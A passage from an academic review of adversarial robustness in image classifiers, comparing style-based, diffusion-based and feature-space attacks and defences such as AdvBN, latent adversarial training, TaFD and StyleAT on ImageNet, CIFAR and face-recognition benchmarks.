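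On ImageNet, the evidence about scale comes mostly from networks without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on six groups of image changes, including random shifts in colour and contrast, geometric masks over the image, and artistic renditions of the same objects. These changes were not optimised against the network being tested, so they are far easier to withstand than a white-box attack.

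Success rates here count only images that the model first classified correctly, or an estimate of that share where no clean version existed. When Zimmerli and colleagues considered data alone, a tenfold increase went with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the average success rate. A tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of 13.4 points. But larger models usually train on more data, so they also fitted both together:

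success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

In this fit, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by less than half a point, while ten times as many parameters still lower it by 12.5 points. The formula gives about 42% for a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, and about 20% for DINOv2-G, with 1.14 billion parameters and 142 million images. DINOv2-G's actual rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all, so model and data size can't be the whole explanation. Zimmerli and colleagues point to the careful selection of its training images.

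They also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images, half of which had geometric masks added. This made the networks robust to masks with new shapes, scales and rotations, but not new colours. By contrast, six human participants choosing among ten classes averaged over 93% accuracy at every mask opacity. The masks are neither pixel-bounded nor optimised, but the results fit the coverage explanation, since the networks became robust only to changes similar to those in training.

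It is unknown whether these trends hold for white-box attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. A larger network may resist random masks well, but an attacker with access to its gradients may still be able to find a harmful one.

### Attacks that use image generators

Most newer attacks without a pixel limit use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. The diffusion model replaces the style attack's decoder and usually produces more natural pictures.

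Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, convert a photograph into the internal code of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and adjust the code until the resulting picture fools a classifier. This can change the picture's colours, textures and content details. Images made this way also fool other networks. The attack beat earlier unrestricted attacks by an average of 13.3 to 50.4% on ordinary models and 16.8 to 48.0% on defended ones.

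*AdvDiff* (2023) describes an attack that can use any pretrained diffusion model that generates pictures of a requested class. The attacker requests one class and steers the denoising steps towards pictures that the classifier assigns to a different one. On ImageNet, this attack had higher success rates and better image quality than earlier attacks based on image generators.

Both comparisons rank attacks but do not measure how much adversarial training helps. Measuring that would require running the same attack on two networks that differ only in whether they were adversarially trained.

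*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) gives more detail about defended networks. It uses transferred attacks, in which the attacker makes images that fool an ordinary ViT-B and then tries them on other networks. The results include an older attack called SAE. The first column gives the error rate with no attack.

| Network | No attack | SAE |
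|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (three-model version) | 6.8% | 25.7% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (four-model version) | 8.9% | 29.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 2.6% | 20.0% |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained | 8.4% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained to balance shape and texture | 4.1% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained to prefer shape | 6.7% | 49.6% |

The study concludes that defences built for pixel attacks "remain ineffective against unrestricted adversarial attacks". This is too strong for SAE, because the four adversarially trained networks still classified at least 61% of the images correctly. The ViT-B probably did worst of the four because it shares its architecture with the network the attacker used.

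The two ResNet-50 networks had no adversarial training, so their results are not direct evidence about a robust ResNet. The one trained to prefer shape failed most often, which is evidence against the idea that a shape preference is enough to defend a network. The Inception networks are also poor stand-ins for ResNet152-Adv, because Ganeshan and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks from the same families were weak even against pixel attacks.

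### Where robust networks and people disagree

Researchers can also use an image generator to test whether robust networks place class boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two of their four adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, then asked people which network was right.

They used BigGAN, an older kind of generator, which makes a picture from 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes. For networks f and g and two classes A and B, they searched for the picture x that minimised

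−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This is lowest when f is certain of class A and g is certain of class B, for instance "lion" and "race car". The search adjusted only 130 numbers. It tried 22 candidates in each round and kept the direction of the most successful ones, using the networks' output probabilities but not their gradients. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures in the final set by choosing between the two classes.

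An individual's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' predictions matched people's answers no more often than chance: 51.3% of the time for the ResNet-101, 50.8% for the ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for the Swin-L and 48.6% for the ViT-B. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, every network stayed close to 50%.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. The design did not require all four to be equally bad. If one network's boundaries had matched people's, it would have agreed with their answers about 86% of the time, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation, and the other three would have fallen below 50%.

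Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the general mismatch. On average they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that were larger or more accurate under PGD did not agree with people more often, but with only 17 networks, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

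These pictures lie far outside the pixel limit, so the result does not contradict the networks' pixel robustness. Reznik and colleagues did not test networks without adversarial training, so the training may still have brought the ones they tested closer to people than they would otherwise have been. But the study shows that the problem also appears in newer, more robust designs such as Swin-L, not just in old ResNets.

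### Effects by type of attack

The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy, compared with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attack type | Effect of pixel training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elastic warps, white-box | Effective protection for ResNet-50 | Kang and colleagues |
| Medium elastic warps, white-box | Gain of about 7 points | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| JPEG, white-box | Gain of 7 points with L-infinity training, 40 with L2 | Kaufmann and colleagues |
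| Wood, glitch and snow, white-box | Gains of 12 to 18 points | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Pixelation, white-box | Gain of 5 to 9 points | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Kaleidoscope and Gabor, white-box | Gain of less than 2 points | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| SAE, transferred from ViT-B | Unclear; 20% to 39% error on adversarially trained Inception and ViT networks | *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* |
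| Generated pictures, searched without gradients | Unclear; four robust networks matched people only at chance, with no ordinary networks for comparison | Reznik and colleagues |

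## Does training on feature-space attacks close the gap?

Adversarial training can use any attack that runs fast enough to produce images during training. Xu and colleagues trained a network on the style attack in 2020. It resisted that attack better than an ordinary network did but still misclassified most attacked images, and it had almost no resistance to PGD. Later methods train on a wider range of changes, but their gains against attacks outside the pixel limit are mostly modest.

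### Training on one attack and testing on four

Xu and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one against PGD, one against the semantic attack and one against the style attack. They ran untargeted versions of all three attacks on every network, using 1,000 random test images. They also ran the HSV attack, with 100 random tries per image. The last four columns give attack success rates, so lower numbers mean a more robust network.

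| Network | Clean accuracy | Style | HSV | Semantic | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD-trained | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Semantic-trained | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Style-trained | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

PGD training lowered PGD's success rate by 55 percentage points but the style attack's by only 6. Style training lowered the style attack's success rate by 27 points and the HSV attack's by 14, probably because both attacks change colour. It lowered PGD's success rate by only 7 points. Training on PGD or the style attack therefore left the network vulnerable to the other. Style training reduced clean accuracy the least, by 9.7 points, compared with 14.0 for PGD training and 15.2 for semantic training.

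According to the paper's main text, PGD training also gives some protection against the semantic attack but none against the HSV attack. An appendix states the reverse, but the table supports the main text. With PGD training, the semantic attack's success rate fell by 21 points and the HSV attack's rose by 3.

PGD training may still help slightly against the HSV attack. If the reported rates include images that the networks misclassified without any attack, the HSV attack succeeded on 59.0% of initially correct images for the ordinary network and 55.3% for the PGD-trained one. With 1,000 images, that difference is within sampling error.

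Xu and colleagues found that style training protected less against the style attack than PGD training did against the PGD attack. They suggested that either their study was too preliminary or feature-space training is inherently harder. Their settings also favoured PGD training. The PGD-trained network was trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255 but tested at 4/255, whereas the style attack ran for 400 steps in training and 2,000 in the test. The style-trained network also had 25 passes through the data, a quarter as many as the other two networks. The comparison therefore can't show that resistance to style changes is harder to learn.

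### More attack steps and deeper networks

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps in training and the size of the network.

| Network | Attack steps in training | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Style attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 100 | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 100 | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 200 | 25 | 81.9% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 400 | 25 | 82.4% | 73.3% |
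| Wide ResNet-18 | 200 | 25 | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-28 | 200 | 25 | 84.5% | 66.4% |

The 50-step and 200-step ResNet-18 runs both used 5,000 attack steps per training image, but the 200-step run lowered the style attack's success rate by 9.5 points more. Stronger attacks over fewer passes through the training data were therefore a better use of computation. Doubling the steps per attack to 400 made almost no further difference.

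Depth helped more than width. Increasing depth from 18 to 28 layers lowered the attack success rate by 7.3 points, although up to 2.6 of those points could come from the deeper network's higher clean accuracy. A network as deep as ResNet-152 might be more robust still, but this single comparison is weak evidence for that.

### Perturbing channel statistics

The style attack needs hundreds of steps per image, each with a pass through the decoder. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, avoided the decoder by perturbing the means and spreads inside the classifier itself. Their method, Adversarial Batch Normalization or AdvBN, splits a trained network in two and changes the activations f that pass from the first part to the second:

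f′ = δ_σ · (f − μ) + δ_μ · μ, with |δ_σ − 1| ≤ ε and |δ_μ − 1| ≤ ε

Here μ is a channel's mean, and each channel has its own two factors. The formula is nearly the same as the style attack's, which uses the factors e^s and e^m. On ImageNet, Shu and colleagues inserted the AdvBN layer after the first group of blocks in a ResNet-50 and trained as follows:

1. Run a batch of 256 images through the early layers and compute the channel statistics.
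2. Take six PGD steps on the factors to raise the network's loss.
3. Update only the later layers, to lower the sum of the losses on the original and the altered activations.

Training with AdvBN takes 20 passes through the data and never computes gradients for the early layers. The limit ε is 1.1, so each factor can vary between −0.1 and 2.1. In a channel with a mean of 2, an activation of 3 can move to between −0.3 and 6.3, whereas the untargeted style attack can only move it to between 2 and 4.5. AdvBN's larger changes are less closely fitted to each image, however, because all images in a batch share the same factors, while the style attack chooses them separately for each image.

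Shu and colleagues measured the top-1 accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with Instagram filters, black-and-white sketches of the same classes, and photographs repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings.

| Training | Instagram filters | Sketches | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| Pixel adversarial training | 68.2% | 25.3% | 9.1% |
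| AdvBN | 69.5% | 27.9% | 11.9% |
| AutoAugment | 70.1% | 26.7% | 8.2% |
| AutoAugment and AdvBN | 71.1% | 30.3% | 14.1% |

AdvBN improved all three scores with or without AutoAugment, which alters training images with a fixed set of operations. Clean accuracy also rose, from 76.1% to 77.0%, partly because the network keeps separate normalisation statistics for original and altered activations, so training on the altered ones interferes less with clean images. AdvBN also reduced errors on foggy and low-contrast images, the two corruptions that hurt the pixel-trained ResNet-50 most in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

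The best position for the AdvBN layer depended on the test. When Shu and colleagues moved it one group of blocks deeper and kept AutoAugment, accuracy on repainted photographs rose from 14.1% to 19.5%, but errors on corrupted images increased. Moving it another group deeper lowered accuracy on the repainted photographs to 11.0% and clean accuracy to 75.3%.

Even at 19.5% accuracy, the network misclassified about four in five repainted photographs. These tests are also much easier than the style attack, because nobody chose the filters or paintings to fool this network.

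Shu and colleagues built something close to a style attack to see what AdvBN does to a picture. They inserted AdvBN after a VGG-19 encoder, used the rest of VGG-19 to compute the loss, and decoded the altered activations into images. The methods they tried did consistently worse on these images. The search used VGG-19's gradients, so this amounts to a transfer attack. An attacker who used the defended ResNet's own gradients would probably cause more errors.

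### Style cues inside the pixel limit

A defence can use style in training without preparing the network for visible changes of style. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, pick a random image from another class and push the training image towards it in three ways at once. They match its style, its activations and its label, but no pixel value may change by more than 8/255. The style loss is the squared difference between the two images' Gram matrices,

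G = f fᵀ

where each row of f holds one channel's activations, so each entry of G measures how strongly two channels respond together. The attack takes a single step. Training then pulls the altered image's activations towards those of the original and pushes the original's away from those of the image from the other class.

On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained this way kept 93.3% clean accuracy, only two points below an ordinary network. It scored 80.7% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, its accuracy fell to 71.8%, 8.9 points below its PGD score, while TRADES dropped only 2.9 points. PGD evidently missed many damaging perturbations within the limit, and a stronger attack might find more, so both scores may overstate the network's robustness.

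Naseer and colleagues also tested attacks that cover a rectangle of the picture, and report good robustness to natural changes such as blur, rain and altered contrast. None of these tests re-renders the picture's style, as Xu and colleagues' attack does. The coverage argument gives little reason to expect protection against that attack, because every training image stayed within the same small pixel limit.

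### Several pixel limits at once

Another approach is to train on several pixel distances. Tramèr and Boneh's method trains on the most damaging of several separate attacks, and it extends easily to L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits together. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that each of these attacks ignores the perturbations that the other two limits allow. Their method, multi steepest descent, combines the three distances in one attack. At every step it computes the best move under each distance, projects each candidate back within its own limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

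On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for the three distances, accuracy against the worst of the attacks was 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for simpler combinations. On MNIST, it was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best alternative.

The style attack lies well outside this combined region. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network in Xu and colleagues' tests, its average L-infinity distance was 0.27 and its average L2 distance 4.08, about nine and eight times the limits above. The L1 distance follows roughly from a general inequality:

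‖δ‖₁ ≥ ‖δ‖₂² / ‖δ‖∞ ≈ 4.08² / 0.27 ≈ 62

That is five times the L1 limit of 12, so training on more pixel distances does not cover the style attack unless the limits are also much larger. A network can hardly learn to classify every image within limits that wide.

### Perceptual distances and hidden activations

Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel limit with one on LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's activations. This resembles the limit in D2B, so training with it may be a more suitable defence than training with any pixel distance. According to *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending face recognition, the original tests covered only imperceptible perturbations and spatial changes. Those tests don't show whether the method would withstand D2B's stronger settings or a visible change of style.

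Latent adversarial training drops the image from the attack altogether. If g₁ is the first part of the network and g₂ the rest, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(g₂(g₁(x) + d), y) ]

The attacker adds a perturbation d directly to the hidden activations. AdvBN is a restricted version in which d can only rescale the mean and spread of each channel. In the general version, d can change each neuron's activation separately, as in D2B. This version trains the later layers, which Kumari and colleagues found to be less robust than the network as a whole.

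This training has two weaknesses as a defence against D2B. First, it permits many perturbations that no image could produce, so the network may lose accuracy by learning to resist changes that will never occur. Second, D2B's limits applied to VGG16 in the tests on ResNet152-Adv, so the attack could push the ResNet's own activations further than any limit used in training.

### Pixel and colour attacks together

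Defenders usually want resistance to both pixel and feature-space attacks. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) argue that these two goals compete. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To tell classes apart, the network must remain sensitive along some direction u, so that g · u ≥ C. A small pixel change of length ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖, so the network that best resists such changes has the shortest g that satisfies g · u ≥ C.

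shortest g with no other condition = C / ‖u‖

shortest g that ignores all colour changes = C / dist(u, V)

Here V is the set of directions in which small colour changes move the image, and dist(u, V) is the distance from u to that set. If u = (3, 4) and V is the first axis, then ‖u‖ is 5 and the distance is 4. The shortest possible gradient is C/5 without the requirement to ignore colour and C/4 with it, so ignoring colour raises the network's minimum sensitivity to small pixel changes by 25%. The argument covers only small changes and networks that ignore colour completely, but it makes a trade-off plausible whenever colour helps to identify the object.

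TaFD is designed to reduce the conflict by using different network weights for different attacks. Pixel attacks mostly add fine detail, while colour attacks vary slowly across the picture, so their frequency patterns differ. A small classifier uses these patterns to assign each image to one of six groups. Several layers of the main network then filter the image's frequencies and use a separate set of weights for that group. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. ACE is a colour attack, and the average covers two pixel attacks and five colour attacks.

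| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | ACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP, a method designed to balance several pixel distances, matched a network trained only on L-infinity attacks but failed almost completely against ACE, even though its training included colour attacks. TaFD was more balanced and had better clean accuracy, but was only about half as accurate as RAMP under the L-infinity attack.

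The paper's abstract reports that TaFD improves average robust accuracy by about 11% over the strongest alternative, but that figure comes from the best of six combinations of dataset and network. In four of the others, the gain was between 5.5 and 8.7 points. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-34, TaFD did 1.9 points worse than the best alternative.

These tests provide little evidence about robustness to unseen attacks, because TaFD was trained on the same types of attack used in the tests. TaFD still had the highest average, 28.8% on CIFAR-100, when warped images and images altered through a generator were added, but its training included those attacks too. The evaluation used 100 steps for the pixel attacks and kept the training settings for the rest, so the colour attacks may have been too weak to show the worst case.

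Xie, He and Fang also tested an attacker who knows about the grouping and tries to mislead the classifier that does it. The attacker often misled this classifier, whose accuracy fell to nearly zero under the L-infinity attack, but the main network's accuracy did not fall. They attribute this partly to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. If they are right, the test is limited as evidence of robustness, because a better attacker would choose which wrong group to aim for and then attack the weights for that group.

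### A ResNet-152 for face recognition

The defence in *StyleAT* is the closest in architecture to ResNet152-Adv. Shapira and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 to classify whether two photographs show the same person, with a threshold that accepts about 1% of mismatched pairs. Their attack, BoundStyle, converts a face into the internal code of StyleGAN3, an image generator, and changes the code by a distance of at most β until the model no longer matches the two photographs. The edits can alter age, pose and lighting, so "style" here covers more than a channel's mean and spread.

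StyleAT fine-tunes the network on original faces, BoundStyle edits, and BoundStyle edits with an added pixel perturbation of up to 24/255. BoundStyle runs for three steps in training and 30 in the tests. The tests also include DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack that was not used in training. In the table, LFW and VGG-Face are collections of face photographs, and the attacker knows the defended network's weights. Each percentage is the share of matching pairs that the network still accepts.

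| Attack and limit | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 30.3% | 41.9% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

The defence did not reduce clean accuracy, and it helped against both attacks on LFW. On VGG-Face, the gain at the strongest setting was 0.7 points for each attack, or about one of the 156 pairs. Shapira and colleagues found that people also became much worse at matching faces at those settings, so some of the failures may be reasonable.

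StyleAT looks far better when the attacker doesn't know the defence. On LFW, under the strongest DiffPrivate setting, it raised the accuracy of a second network, RepVGG, from 38.0% to 88.9% when the attacker had prepared the images on the undefended network. When the attacker used the defended network itself, accuracy was 50.0%, which reduced the gain from 51 points to 12.

Shapira and colleagues also measured what the pixel perturbations contribute. Training with these perturbations changed robustness to BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction but raised robustness to DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points. DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible edits, which would explain the difference. StyleAT's success against DiffPrivate, an attack unseen in training, therefore probably comes partly from ordinary pixel training. The BoundStyle result is further evidence that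 pixel training does little against changes in a picture's visible features.

### The missing ImageNet test

None of the results above shows how an ImageNet ResNet-152 trained on feature-space attacks would fare against the style attack or D2B if the attacker knew the defence. StyleAT used a ResNet-152, but on faces and against other attacks. AdvBN perturbs the same statistics as the style attack and works on ImageNet, but its main results are for a ResNet-50 and fixed changes of style. Only Xu and colleagues ran the style attack directly against a network trained on it, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

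The CIFAR-10 result may be too optimistic for ImageNet, where an attacker has four times as many style values to adjust and 999 wrong labels to choose from instead of nine. A deeper network and a longer training run could offset some of this, but the CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't measure how much.

It is even harder to predict whether style training would protect against D2B. D2B changes individual neurons, so a network trained only on shifts in whole channels would not have seen most of its perturbations. Style training also left the ResNet-18 with almost no robustness to PGD, which suggests that a network would need training on D2B images or on a mixture of attacks.

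Computation alone doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. The style training on CIFAR-10 used 400 attack steps on each of 25 passes, or 10,000 steps per image. Xie and colleagues' pixel training of the ResNet-152 used 3,300. If each step took the same amount of computation, style training would take roughly 20,000 GPU-hours instead of 6,700. The encoder and decoder would add to this, but halving the steps to 200 barely reduced robustness on CIFAR-10.
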